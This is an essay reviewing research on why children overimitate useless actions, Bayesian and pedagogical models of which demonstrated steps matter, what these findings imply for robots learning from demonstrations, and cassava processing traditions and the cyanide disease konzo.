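According to *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children*, children copy a useless action more when the demonstrator performs it with the same tool as the useful action. A tool that visibly works in one step may seem to work in the other too.

Many children copy steps they see no reason for. Kenward and colleagues (2011) asked five-year-olds why they were going to perform each of two actions, only one of which was necessary. The children could explain the necessary action, but many said they did not know why they would do the other. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, used simple, familiar objects, which left little room for confusion. Still, 62 per cent of the children copied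 a useless action at least once, and copying increased with age. Children who had copied an action then rated it as sillier than did children who had not copied it.

The result with the separated halves also depends on the situation. Hoehl and colleagues note that children do copy actions on disconnected objects in other studies, where an adult usually stays in the room. In the experiment by Lyons, Young and Keil, the child was alone and had been told during training that useless actions were silly. Mistaken beliefs may be enough to produce copying under those conditions, but they can't explain the copying in the other studies.

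### Copying first and refining later

Whiten and his colleagues have a more flexible explanation, which they call "copy-all, refine later". Most things adults do deliberately serve a purpose, so a child who copies all of them will nearly always learn the steps that matter, along with a few useless ones to drop later. The child is following a rule of thumb and need not believe anything in particular about each step.

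The zoo study fits this fairly well. People copied useless steps after watching a stranger only once, and she had left by the time they tried the box. Whiten and colleagues also point out that some people of every age left out all the useless steps, which should not happen if copying is automatic.

More direct evidence comes from children who already knew something about the task. Schleihauf and colleagues (2018) first showed five-year-olds the short way to open a box. When another adult later added useless actions, the children performed them no more often than children who had seen no demonstration. Wood and colleagues (2013) found that children who had explored a box on their own were less likely to adopt useless steps than children who had learned about it from someone else. The carry-over study found more copying after children had failed at a task. Together, these results suggest that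 people rely more on a demonstration when their own understanding has proved inadequate.

Seeing a shorter method does not always make children drop the extra steps, however. In an experiment that Hoehl ran with other colleagues in 2014, an adult who had played with the children taught them a long method. They then watched a second adult succeed with a short one. The children switched to the short method if the second adult talked to them and looked at them, but kept the useless steps if she ignored them. They were alone with the box at the time and free to do as they liked.

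The "refine later" part has also had little testing. Most of these studies last one session, so a child has no time to get bored with a useless step. The adults at the zoo had never seen the box before, despite decades of refining other habits. To find out whether people later drop the useless steps they copied, researchers would have to leave a box with a family for a month and count how many remain.

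### Copying as learning a rule

Children may also copy a step because they think it is how the thing is done. A footballer could carry the ball across the line, for example, but that would not be football. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013), in *Why do children overimitate?*, tested for this attitude by checking whether children hold others to the same standard. A child who has learned a rule has reason to object when somebody gets the result without the extra step, while a child who copies from confusion does not.

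The study involved 95 children aged three and five. In one of the games, the experimenter performed a useless action, turning a clock hand on a separate box, and then lifted some barriers so that a marble rolled down and rang a bell. With half the children, she talked about the goal, saying she was going to ring the bell. With the others, she first showed how to ring the bell and then said she would show them something else, called "daxing", which made the whole routine sound like an activity with its own name. After the child's first turn, a puppet played twice, once with the useless action and once without.

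When the puppet left the action out, children clearly protested in 29 per cent of trials, and about half of them did so at least once. Most protests used words like "must". The children almost never protested when the puppet included the action. They protested more about daxing than about ringing the bells, even counting only protests made after the bell had rung, when they had seen that the marble would roll without the clock hand.

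The children also kept copying the useless action after they watched the puppet succeed without it. They did so somewhat less often, but all except one still copied it in at least one of the three games.

The protests are strong evidence that some children see a useless step as compulsory, but weaker evidence that they copy it for that reason. Calling the game "daxing" increased the protests but made no significant difference to how often the children copied, perhaps because nearly all of them were copying already. The children also didn't clearly protest most of the times the puppet left the step out. In a warm-up, the puppet had made mistakes, such as trying to put a puzzle piece in the wrong place, to encourage the children to correct it. That would have made it easier for them to speak up, and may have suggested that there were mistakes to find.

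Whiten and colleagues doubt that rules explain the zoo visitors' behaviour. A stranger opening a box once hardly establishes a custom, and she gave no sign that she was teaching anyone. Why a child picks up such rules is a separate question from whether a group gains anything by enforcing them.

### Copying to belong

The fourth explanation is that people copy to get on with the person they copy. In an experiment by Nielsen and Blank (2011), children watched two adults open a box, one with useless actions and one without. One adult then left and the other handed over the box. The children knew both methods, but they performed the useless actions if the adult who had used them was still there and left them out if she had gone.

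Several results are hard to explain by friendliness alone. In the 2014 experiment, children were as likely to copy useless steps from a stranger who had never looked at them as from an adult who had played with them. Zoo visitors copied useless steps even after the person who demonstrated them had walked away. A child who wants the experimenter to like them also has no obvious reason to tell a puppet off.

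Schleihauf, Hoehl and colleagues (2020), in *Preschoolers’ Motivation to Over-Imitate Humans and Robots*, showed five- and six-year-olds videos of either a woman or a small humanoid robot taking a golden marble out of a transparent box. In the first video, the demonstrator moved a lever and pressed a button, neither of which did anything, before opening a flap and pulling the marble out with a magnetic rod. In the second, the demonstrator used only the flap and the rod. In the third, the demonstrator used the lever and button again. The child had a turn after each video.

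The children used whichever method they had just seen, whether the woman or the robot demonstrated it. By the third turn, they had already got a marble out themselves without touching the lever or the button, so they could hardly have thought that either was necessary. Their return to the long method therefore counts against mistaken beliefs as the explanation for their copying. It also fits poorly with "refine later", because they had already refined their method before they went back to the long one.

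The children may have wanted to please the robot, which greeted them and seemed to make eye contact. Or they may have taken the videos as three rounds of a game of copying the demonstrator. The second reading would explain why the order of the methods matters so much. In the 2018 study, children who saw the short method first ignored the useless steps later. Seeing an odd routine first may make children think the routine is what counts.

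### How the explanations fit together

Hoehl and colleagues conclude that no single explanation covers all the results, and that copying depends on how far the situation is about learning to get a result and how much social pressure there is to comply. In a 2018 article, Keupp and colleagues make the related argument that "overimitation" is a misleading name, because it assumes that the goal was to get the reward. If the child took the goal to be daxing, then turning the clock hand was part of it, and the child copied the right amount.

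This explanation is reasonable, but it has so many parts that it can fit almost any result after the fact. Researchers can call a situation social when children copy and practical when they don't. Hoehl and colleagues do make some predictions that could fail, such as that children will copy less from people they dislike, whatever the situation.

*Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* gives that prediction mixed support. Children copied kind and unkind demonstrators equally until they knew more than one way to do the task, and only then began to favour the kind ones. This would help explain several other findings. When children have seen just one method, they copy it from almost anyone, including a stranger who ignores them. Who is present seems to matter more when they have a choice of methods, as they did in Nielsen and Blank's experiment. Children seem to copy to learn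 how to do the task when they know one method, and more to get along with others when they know several.

A robot that has watched a single cook make flatbread has only one method and no alternative to compare it with. Four-year-olds copy nearly every step they see, and the robot has much less background knowledge than they do.

### What this means for machines

None of these experiments tested whether copying is worthwhile. The researchers designed each extra step to do nothing, so anyone who copied it wasted effort and anyone who dropped it was right about the mechanism. The studies can therefore measure how often learners copy useless steps, but not how often they drop useful ones. A robot that dropped every step without a visible effect would get the best possible score on all the transparent boxes, but in the kitchen it would also stop checking for gas.

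The chimpanzees' approach has the same limitation. They copied the useless steps when they could not see the box's mechanism and skipped them when they could. This worked because the transparent walls showed everything that mattered about the box. A video of a cook leaves out the gas, the bacteria and the family's expectations, even though it seems complete. A robot that followed the chimpanzees' rule would need to know when its view was incomplete.

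An experiment could test the value of copying by hiding a mechanism in some of the boxes, so that sliding the bolt does nothing on most attempts but prevents the door from jamming on, say, every twentieth. Nobody could see the benefit from a few demonstrations. Researchers could then let children and adults use the boxes for several weeks, and compare the time that copiers waste on useless bolts with the rewards that others lose to jammed doors. They could also see whether people who copy at first stop sliding the bolt too soon.

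"Copy first, refine later" also works only if the learner does refine later. A child keeps using things for years, hears explanations, asks questions and sees other people do the same job differently. Many robots use a policy that doesn't change after training, so they would keep every useless step. A robot that does keep learning could drop steps that matter, such as the gas check.

Children also copy more selectively than plain behaviour cloning does, and they generally leave out actions that look accidental. In a study by Want and Harris (2001), for example, the demonstrator said "Oops" after a mistaken action, and three-year-olds did not copy the mistake.

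Children also improve on the way an adult performs a useless step. In a study by Lyons, Young and Keil, the experimenter turned a wire basket on one object for no reason. Sometimes he used a handle on top, which made the basket hard to turn. Of the children who copied him after seeing this, 78 per cent still turned the basket but chose an easier grip. A robot that did the same would make sure that the gas valve ends up closed, without necessarily copying the way the cook twists her wrist. This compromise is useful only for steps that leave something in a different state.

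The results with the robot demonstrator suggest that the steps a robot performs or omits could also affect the people who watch it. Children copied the useless lever and button steps from a robot as readily as from a woman, and left them out when the robot did. A child who grows up with a kitchen robot may learn from it to tap the rolling pin, and may never learn about the gas check if the robot skips it.

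## Working out which steps matter from repeated demonstrations and the teacher's knowledge

Most children in the puzzle-box studies saw only one way to open the box, so they had nothing to compare it with. Seeing several methods can help a learner work out which steps matter. If one cook taps her rolling pin and another doesn't, and both make good bread, the tap probably does nothing for the bread. Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011), in *Children’s imitation of causal action sequences is influenced by statistical and pedagogical evidence*, modeled this reasoning mathematically and tested the model on preschool children. They also worked out what a learner should conclude when the demonstrator is deliberately teaching.

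### A model of which actions cause the result

Suppose someone knocks on a toy (A), rolls it (B) and squeezes it (C), and it plays music. In the model, the possible causes are the whole sequence ABC and its two endings, BC and C. A hypothesis is a set of one or more of these sequences, each of which is sufficient to make the toy play. Under each hypothesis, the sequences in the set always work and nothing else does, so a single conflicting demonstration rules it out. The remaining hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, so the learner's prior beliefs determine which is most likely.

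The prior gives each sequence *a*, with |*a*| actions, these odds of being a cause:

odds(*a*) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × exp(β(|*a*| − 2))

A value of *p* below 0.5 represents the belief that only a few sequences work. A positive β represents the belief that adults don't waste actions, which makes longer sequences more likely to be causes. (This β is unrelated to the β for reliability in the noisy-choice model.) The values that best fitted the children's behaviour were *p* = 0.1 and β = 1.4, which give odds of 0.45 for a sequence of three actions, 0.11 for two and 0.03 for one. The relative probability of a hypothesis is the product of the odds of the sequences in it.

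To choose what to do, the learner in the model picks a hypothesis in proportion to its probability, then picks one of its sequences at random. The table shows how often the learner would choose each sequence after different demonstrations, where D and E are other opening actions. Buchsbaum and colleagues worked out the second and fourth rows, and the other two follow from the same formula.

| Demonstrations | ABC | DBC | EBC | BC | C |
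|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC works | 0.74 | – | – | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| ABC and DBC work | 0.28 | 0.28 | – | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| ABC, DBC and EBC work | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| ABC works, DBC fails | 1 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

After ABC and DBC both work, the model ranks BC slightly above the other sequences, although nobody has demonstrated BC on its own. The most probable single hypothesis, at 41 per cent, is still that ABC and DBC are separate causes, but its probability is split between two sequences. If a third opening action also works, separate causes become less plausible because there would have to be three of them. If DBC had failed, only ABC could be the cause, because the person would also have performed BC and C and heard no music.

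Repeating the same demonstration makes no difference in this model. The first row would be the same after 300 successes with ABC, because every hypothesis that explains one success explains them all. But in the noisy-choice model, each repetition is further evidence that the person values the step. That model is used to infer what the person wants, while this one is used to infer what makes the toy play.

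### What children did with the same evidence

In the first experiment, 81 children with an average age of four and a half watched an experimenter try to make a toy play music. She told them that she didn't know how it worked. She performed five sequences of three actions, each of them twice, and then handed over the toy. Each child saw one of three patterns of evidence:

- In the ABC pattern, ABC worked all three times it appeared among the five sequences, and two other sequences ending in C failed.
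- In the BC pattern, ABC, DBC and EBC worked, while ADC and AEC failed.
- In the C pattern, the experimenter performed the same five sequences as in the BC pattern, and all of them worked.

The table shows how many children did what on their first attempt.

| Evidence | A whole successful sequence | Only BC | Only C | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC pattern | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| BC pattern | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
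| C pattern | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |

Seven children performed only BC, which they had never seen anyone do. If children automatically stored every deliberate action as part of how the toy worked, they should have performed a whole sequence each time. The children who performed only C make it unlikely that the others shortened the sequence out of confusion, because the two conditions had identical actions and differed only in their results.

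The children dropped actions less often than the model predicted. For the ABC pattern, its formula gives BC a share of 0.22, but only one child chose it. For the BC pattern, the formula splits about equally between BC and the whole sequences, while seven children chose BC and ten chose whole sequences. Buchsbaum and colleagues report a correlation of 0.93 between the model's predictions and the children's choices, although they had set *p* and β to fit those same choices. About a third of the children also did something else, such as trying a new combination. Each child made only one attempt, so the data can't show whether individual children weigh probabilities or whether different children simply settle on different answers.

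### When some demonstrators leave the step out

Evans, Laland and colleagues (2017), in *Selective copying of the majority suggests children are broadly “optimal-” rather than “over-” imitators*, tested whether children copy a useless step when only some demonstrators perform it. Children aged four to six watched a video of four women getting a sticker out of a transparent box. The useless step was sliding a door open and shut twice beforehand. On their first attempt, 86 per cent of the children copied this step when all four women did it, 41 per cent when three did, and 14 per cent when only one did. Among children who had seen no video, 16 per cent slid the door.

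So a single person who left the step out cut the copying by half. She was one of four women but had extra influence because Evans and colleagues had the odd one out demonstrate three times and the others once each. The children saw three demonstrations with the useless step and three without it, whether three women performed it or only one. A policy trained by behaviour cloning on either set of six recordings would learn to slide the door half the time. The children instead responded to how many people performed the step, which makes sense if one person's repeated demonstrations reflect a single habit.

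One success without the step is enough to show that the mechanism doesn't need it, however many people perform it. The gap between 41 and 14 per cent suggests that the children also cared about what most people do. That influence faded with practice. When three of the four women had slid the door, only 21 per cent of the children slid it on all three of their own attempts, compared with 70 per cent when all four women had.

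### What a teacher's choice adds

When a demonstrator knows how something works, their choice of what to show is also evidence about which steps matter. *Sensitivity to Ostension is Not Sufficient for Pedagogical Reasoning by Toddlers* (Tecwyn, Seed and Buchsbaum, 2020) sets out three models of how a demonstrator chooses. Suppose a learner thinks there is an even chance that flatbread needs the rolling-pin tap, and then sees a cook tap the pin, roll the dough and produce good bread.

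- If she chose her actions without regard to the result, the tap is uninformative, and the probability that it is necessary stays at 50 per cent.
- If she wanted good bread and picked at random between the methods that work, she would always tap if the tap were necessary and half the time if it weren't. The probability rises to 67 per cent.
- If she is teaching, she favours demonstrations that lead the learner to the right answer. When the tap is unnecessary, making good bread without it would settle the question, so she would include it only a third of the time. The probability rises to 75 per cent, assuming that she shows only methods that work.

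Teaching adds much less to the inference when a step looked pointless to begin with. With a starting probability of 10 per cent, the three results are 10, 18 and 19 per cent. The teacher expects the learner to disregard such a step, so she loses little by leaving it in.

Buchsbaum and colleagues tested the effect of teaching with 27 new children. They used the BC pattern again, but the experimenter said that she knew how the toy worked and would show them. Fourteen children performed a whole successful sequence, 13 did something else, and none performed only BC. In the first experiment, seven had performed only BC after seeing identical actions and results. The children seem to have reasoned that someone who knew BC was enough would have shown them only BC. The model predicted this shift without any change to *p* or β. But the comparison group came from the earlier experiment, so the researchers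 had not randomly assigned children to the two kinds of demonstrator.

In the later comparison of children with capuchins, Buchsbaum and colleagues demonstrated a sequence of two actions. Tecwyn and colleagues report that children aged three to five copied both actions when the demonstrator addressed them as a teacher, even if the first action was on a separate box, unconnected to the one that produced the reward. The children were less likely to copy the action on the separate box if the demonstrator got the reward deliberately but ignored them.

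Tecwyn and colleagues gave the same task to 42 toddlers aged 18 to 30 months. The toddlers used the first action in 12 per cent of their successful attempts, compared with 67 per cent for the older children. They used it more when both actions were on the same box, but teaching made no significant difference. Children may therefore have to learn to reason about a teacher's intentions. However, the toddlers strongly preferred explanations with a single action, which could have hidden any effect of teaching. They had also all started with an earlier session in which they watched one action produce a sticker.

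Teaching can lead children to explore less. In *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 preschoolers a toy with four hidden functions, one of which was a squeak. Some children first had a lesson in which the experimenter said she would show them how the toy worked and made it squeak. They went on to discover an average of 0.72 of the other three functions, compared with 1.2 for children who saw her find the squeak by accident and 1.15 for those who saw no demonstration. The taught children had reason to stop looking, since a helpful teacher who knew of more functions would have shown them. With another group, she broke off the lesson because she had forgotten to do something. Those children could not infer that she had shown them everything she knew, and they discovered 1.3.

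A robot that reasoned this way could draw the wrong conclusion from what a lesson leaves out. If the cook says she is showing it how to make flatbread and never mentions gas leaks, it may infer that leaks require no action. The intended audience also matters. In a second experiment by Bonawitz and colleagues, children also explored less after overhearing a lesson given to another child, but not after overhearing one given to an adult. An adult might already know things the teacher would have to show a child. Most cooking videos are for people who know what gas smells like, so a robot shouldn't assume that they cover everything it needs.

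### Robots that treat demonstrations as teaching

People who are teaching add steps that they would otherwise leave out. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cook who makes a point of washing her hands after touching raw chicken, so that a beginner sees that it matters. In one of the paper's experiments, people crossed a grid of coloured tiles, where stepping on some colours lost them points. Half of them only had to reach the goal, while the other half knew that another person would learn from their route which colours were safe. These teachers took detours through safe colours and went back and forth over them, making an average of 1.38 return visits to tiles, compared with 0.10 for the people who were not teaching.

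The teachers' detours did not help them reach the goal, so a filter that removed wasted movement would have deleted those steps. But an ordinary reward-inference algorithm with no model of teaching learned the values of the colours better from the teachers' routes than from the efficient ones. A direct route shows that the goal is worth reaching, and adding a loop over purple tiles also shows that purple is safe.

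A robot can also learn to give clearer demonstrations and to interpret them better. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, used two simulated robot arms, one as teacher and one as learner. Suppose a green and a red block are close together, and the teacher wants to show that blue belongs next to green. Moving the green block to the blue one makes this clear, whereas moving the blue block over could equally mean that blue belongs next to red. The researchers rewarded the teacher when it could infer its own goal from the route it took, and in one version they gave the learner the same kind of reward during practice.

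With 100 demonstrations for each of 35 goals, these two changes raised the combined score for recognising and reaching a goal from 0.15 to 0.62. Changing only the learner gave 0.52, and changing only the teacher gave 0.31, so the learner's training accounts for most of the gain. With 1,000 demonstrations, the improvement was smaller, from 0.70 to 0.82. No people took part. The teacher also gave the learner feedback on whether each guess about the goal was correct, which a video can't do.

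A robot that wrongly assumes a person is teaching can misinterpret what they do. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a robot that watches someone take a path beside a lawn and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. Someone who was just walking might take the path whether or not the grass was forbidden. A teacher would have crossed the grass if it was allowed, to show that it was, so a robot that expects teaching concludes too readily that the grass is forbidden.

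Milli and Dragan proved that mistaking someone who is just doing the task for a teacher hurts a robot's performance at least as much as mistaking a teacher for someone who is just doing the task. The proof compares both mistakes with the case where the robot correctly assumes the person is just doing the task. If the person instead teaches in a way that suits this robot, the robot does at least as well as in that case. If the person is just doing the task but the robot expects teaching, it does no better, because its original assumption was already the best one for that person.

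Milli and Dragan then tested both kinds of robot on the routes from Ho and colleagues' experiment. Even when people were trying to teach, the robot that expected teaching did slightly worse than the one that didn't, although the difference was not significant. One reason is that only 70.0 per cent of these people fitted the teaching model better than the model of someone just doing the task. In simulations, this mix of people explained only part of the shortfall, so real teachers must also depart from the model in other ways. A robot that has to guess whether someone is teaching is therefore safer assuming that the person is just doing the task. But Milli and Dragan counted all wrong inferences equally, and in a kitchen some mistakes are much more dangerous than others.

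### What the rule needs, and where it fails

To use Buchsbaum and colleagues' rule, a machine needs demonstrations that differ in the steps they include. It also needs information about why they differ. Otherwise, if a cook skips resting the dough only when using a flour that doesn't need it, the machine may infer that resting is useless.

This inference also needs recorded failures. In the last row of the earlier table, DBC's failure raises ABC's share to 1. If a developer keeps only successful recordings, as is standard for coding agents, only the evidence in the first row remains and ABC's share falls to 0.74.

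The list of possible causes would also have to be much longer. The model can drop actions only from the beginning of a sequence, which suits a toy with three actions. The rolling-pin tap comes in the middle of the recipe, so the model could drop it only by dropping the mixing and kneading as well. A ten-step recipe has ten sequences that run through to the last step, but 1,023 possible selections of steps, even if their order is fixed. The model also cannot represent steps that come after the result, such as closing the gas valve once the bread is cooked.

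If every demonstrator includes a step and no failed attempt leaves it out, the model can judge whether the step matters only from its prior, however many cooks it watches. The strong preference for copying ABC after a single success comes from β, the assumption that adults don't waste actions. That assumption is reasonable for an adult showing a child a toy, but much less so for a cook with thirty years of habits.

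Steps with rare or delayed benefits cause the opposite error. If a cook skips the gas check once and nothing happens, the model classifies the check as unnecessary. But if the cylinder leaks only one evening in a thousand, each safe evening without the check should barely lower the odds the robot assigns to the check mattering, and it would take about 2,300 such evenings to reduce those odds by a factor of ten. The robot would also have to count a leak as a result, because the bread may be fine whether or not the gas leaks.

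The inference from teaching fails when the teacher is only repeating what someone taught her. A cook who has always tapped the pin because her mother did will include the tap in a lesson whether or not it is necessary, so in the earlier example the probability should stay at 50 per cent. A second cook who learned from the same mother adds no further evidence. Adults can allow for such shared sources. In an experiment in *Sensitivity to Shared Information in Social Learning* (Whalen, Griffiths and Buchsbaum, 2018), people sided with a majority whose members had each seen separate evidence, but not with one whose members had all seen the same piece. Gelpí, Otsubo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience in Children’s Use of Majority Information*, found that four- and five-year-olds trusted both kinds of majority equally.

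A label that records only whether someone was teaching or working would therefore make a robot rely too much on teachers. The label should also record how the teacher knows the step matters, and especially whether she has ever made the bread without it.

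## Cassava and maize processing and the dispute over hidden functions

Hundreds of millions of people in the tropics live on cassava, or manioc, a starchy root that needs long preparation. The preparation protects them, but a cook who left out a step might not notice the difference. Bitter varieties contain a lot of linamarin, which releases cyanide when someone crushes or digests the root. McKey, Cavagnaro and colleagues (2010), in *Chemical ecology in coupled human and natural systems*, describe cassava as the only staple crop that can kill people who prepare it wrongly.

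Many farmers choose to grow bitter cassava. Wilson and Dufour (2017), in *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop*, studied the Tukanoans, an indigenous people of the north-west Amazon. They found that the more toxic varieties yield more, and that women choose a variety mainly by the food they plan to make from it.

### How Tukanoan cooks remove the cyanide

The evolutionary biologist Joseph Henrich made the Tukanoan method famous in his book *The Secret of Our Success*. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints long passages from the relevant chapter. The method has five stages.

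1. Women scrape the roots. The peel contains more cyanide than the flesh, and *Naturally Occurring Plant Food Toxicants and the Role of Food Processing Methods* states that peeling can remove half of the total. That is probably near the upper limit. With the concentrations it gives for bitter roots, 650 parts per million in the peel and 310 in the flesh, the peel would have to make up a third of the root's weight.
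2. They grate the roots. This breaks open the cells and lets an enzyme in the plant reach the linamarin and split it, so that cyanide escapes as a gas.
3. They wash the pulp and separate it into liquid, starch and fibre.
4. They boil the liquid to make a drink.
5. They leave the starch and fibre to sit for two more days, and then bake them.

The order of the steps matters because, as McKey and colleagues explain, boiling or roasting a whole root destroys the enzyme before it can break down the linamarin. Bacteria in the gut can later release cyanide from the linamarin that remains. According to *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*, whole fresh roots usually keep half or more of their cyanide when people boil, bake or fry them.

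The anthropologist Darna Dufour and her colleagues measured the cyanide at the various stages. It dropped at each one and was negligible by the end, according to Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*

Waiting can be an effective step in processing cassava. In *On station trials to investigate options*, Bainbridge (1997) looked for ways to improve a different method, used in Tanzania. Adding a waiting period improved cyanide levels by 80 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for grating and 17 per cent for roasting. A filter that removes idle frames from demonstrations would delete the waiting period, the most effective of the three steps.

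### Henrich's argument

Henrich uses the Tukanoan method to argue that people often do well to copy traditions they don't understand. His argument has five premises:

1. The harm is slow. Chronic cyanide poisoning appears after years of eating cassava that tastes fine, and can cause goitre, nerve damage and paralysis.
2. The last steps seem pointless. A shorter process is enough to remove the bitter taste and prevent vomiting and diarrhoea.
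3. Nobody could learn their use from experience. Where everyone processes the roots fully, a young cook rarely sees a case of poisoning. If she did see a goitre, she would have little reason to blame cassava.
4. The work is costly. Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day on it, so a woman who relied on her own judgement would cut it down.
5. Tukanoans keep all the steps anyway, and peoples in the Americas who have relied on bitter cassava for thousands of years show no evidence of chronic cyanide poisoning.

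He concludes that faithful copying preserved the steps. Over many generations, people learned from healthier and more successful neighbours without knowing which habits helped, and natural selection favoured those who trusted tradition over their own intuitions.

Henrich imagines a Tukanoan mother who decides that the processing is meant to remove bitterness. She tries leaving out steps and finds a shorter method that removes the bitter taste and gives her more time with her children. Her omission test checked only for bitterness, and years or decades later the shorter method makes her family ill.

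### Mercier and Morin's reply

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Olivier Morin don't dispute that the slow harm would be very hard to discover, so the first and third premises stand. They reject the second premise and most of the fourth.

The early steps make cassava less bitter and prevent immediate, violent sickness. Both effects are obvious, so people don't have to take scraping and grating on faith. Mercier and Morin emailed Dufour to ask whether the final wait affected the taste. She replied that it improves the fermentation, which gives the bread a more sourdough taste and a more breadlike texture. Tukanoans prefer it that way, and they often commented on how well a woman made her bread.

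Most of the labour goes into the early steps, whose benefits are plain. Dufour described the last steps as "costly in time, but not effort", and waiting two days for better bread is not strange. If Mercier and Morin are right, Tukanoans have an everyday reason for every step, and Henrich's conclusion does not follow.

They do blur one detail by writing as if the cassava had been boiled before the wait. In Henrich's description, the women boil only the liquid. It would be useful to know whether bread baked without the wait is still bitter. If it is, the last step's purpose is even more obvious.

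The reply also leaves open where the taste for sour bread came from. Dufour called it a "strong cultural preference", and people tend to like the food they grew up with. Earlier Tukanoans may have waited because everyone else did, and their descendants may have come to like the result. Mercier and Morin propose giving people from various cultures bread made with and without the two-day wait. If most of them prefer the bread made with the wait, taste alone could keep the custom going. If they don't, the result is less conclusive, because Tukanoans could still be waiting for a flavour they have learned to enjoy. Researchers could also ask Tukanoan cooks whether they would still wait if a starter gave the same taste and texture in an hour.

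A robot that skipped the wait would leave more cyanide in the bread, whatever the cooks' reasons for waiting. But the reply makes the case a weaker example of people keeping a step that seems pointless to them. The wait looks useless to an outsider who considers only bitterness and sickness, while a Tukanoan could have explained that it makes better bread. A robot that asked would keep the step for a reason unrelated to cyanide. If it later found a quicker way to sour the dough and dropped the wait, it would leave more cyanide in the bread.

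### What happened when people cut the soaking short

Cassava reached Africa about 400 years ago. McKey and colleagues point out that cassava poisoning is a serious public health problem there but virtually unknown in the Amazon. Many African communities have effective methods of their own, such as soaking the roots in water for several days. When people shorten these methods, some develop konzo, a disease that permanently paralyses the legs. After weeks of eating badly processed cassava, the paralysis comes on within days. Konzo mostly affects children and women of childbearing age.

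*Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire* describes one such change, which Banea, Poulter and Rosling investigated in 1989 and 1990. Women in the Bandundu region, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), used to soak cassava roots for four or five nights. After a new highway connected the region to the capital in 1975, traders came with lorries and asked for roots soaked for only two or three nights, because roots soaked longer were softer and broke up on the road. Women who needed cash then shortened the soaking further, to one or two nights.

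Of 50 women interviewed individually, 47 said their own families ate roots soaked for three nights, but in group discussions women said that most families often ate short-soaked roots in the dry season. They knew these roots could cause dizziness, vomiting and diarrhoea within hours, and health staff had told them about the suspected link with konzo. They took the risk because they were poor. What happened in Bandundu therefore doesn't fit well with Henrich's example of an imaginary mother who drops a step because she can't see what it does.

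A neighbouring region had supplied the capital with cassava for decades without any reported outbreaks of konzo. All 20 women interviewed there soaked their roots for at least four nights, and nearly all of them cited a minimum number of nights. The women in Bandundu mentioned no such rule and went by signs such as floating roots and bubbles. The fixed rule may not explain the difference in outbreaks, because the neighbouring region was also less poor and its staple was a steamed cassava loaf that can't be made well without soft, well-soaked roots. As in Mercier and Morin's account of the Tukanoans, people had an obvious reason to keep up a practice that also had a less visible benefit.

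Banea and colleagues also had two local women process roots from one harvest in three shortened ways, and measured the cyanide in the flour. The recommended limit is 10 milligrams per kilogram.

| Form of the roots | Soaking | Drying in the sun | Cyanide in the flour (mg/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 24 hours | 4 days | 115 |
| Pounded into small pieces | 24 hours | 5 to 6 hours | 26 |
| Pounded into small pieces | 45 hours | 8 hours | 185 |

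The longest soaking produced the most toxic flour. It softened the roots, so the women could squeeze out most of the water. The pieces then dried quickly, which stopped the linamarin in them from breaking down. The firmer pieces stayed damp for longer and lost nearly all their linamarin. A learner who knew only that soaking removes cyanide would have ranked the toxicity of the two kinds of pounded flour in the wrong order. Banea and colleagues suggest the advice "Stick to grandmother's methods" for places like Bandundu.

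That advice may not be enough in a drought. *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages* (Nhassico, Bradbury and colleagues, 2015) explains that a cassava plant short of water makes two to four times as much linamarin as usual. Many households in Mozambique respond by switching from sun drying to fermenting the roots in heaps, which halves the cyanide but doesn't remove enough to prevent konzo. A robot that learned a method in wet years could copy it perfectly and still produce dangerous flour in a drought.

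Hunger and war also lead people to cut processing short. A reader's comment below Mercier and Morin's article quotes Hans Rosling, one of the researchers in the Bandundu study, on an outbreak he investigated in 1981. After a terrible harvest, the government was buying processed cassava at record prices. Farmers sold everything they had, came home hungry and ate unprocessed roots from the fields, although everyone knew cassava needed three days of processing. Mercier replied that the symptoms in this outbreak seem to be acute, whereas Henrich's argument concerns slower ones. Nhassico and colleagues write that people may shorten the processing during war, and that thieves may take the flour that is ready to eat.

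### How many people konzo has affected

Nobody knows how many people have konzo. Nzwalo and Cliff (2011), in *Konzo*, counted 6,788 cases in papers published up to 2009, about half of them in the DRC. Unofficial reports put the number in the DRC alone at 100,000 in 2000. The World Health Organization estimates that six African countries have 1,066 new cases and 227 deaths a year, but the estimate relies on reported cases.

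Konzo outbreaks happen in remote places, and doctors have mistaken them for polio or another viral disease. In Mozambique in 1981, a two-month search revealed an outbreak of more than 1,000 cases, and later research found that it had spread further.

Diet affects who gets ill, because the body needs sulphur from protein to turn cyanide into the less harmful thiocyanate, and cassava roots contain very little protein. *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC* (Banea, Bradbury and colleagues, 2015) describes outbreaks in Mozambique, the DRC and Tanzania in which people of the same ethnic group, living only 5 kilometres from the affected villages, had almost no konzo. They had fish from the sea or Lake Victoria, or animals from the forest. An observer who saw a fishing village soak its cassava briefly and stay healthy could easily conclude that the extra nights of soaking were useless, which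 would be dangerous advice for an inland village.

This also weakens Henrich's fifth premise. Tukanoans eat fish too, so their good health doesn't show how much the last two days of waiting protect them.

The causes of konzo are not fully settled. Nzwalo and Cliff note that most of the evidence that cyanide causes it comes from comparing whole communities, and that no other source of cyanide is known to cause the same damage. Other compounds in cassava may contribute.

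Badly processed cassava may also harm children who can walk normally. In *Dietary cyanogen exposure and early child neurodevelopment*, Kashala-Abotnes, Sombo and colleagues (2018) tested 114 young children in a part of the DRC badly affected by konzo, none of whom was on the local register of cases. Children whose household flour contained more cyanide scored lower on early development, after adjustment for factors such as family wealth and nutrition. The study measured each child only once, so other differences between the households might explain the lower scores.

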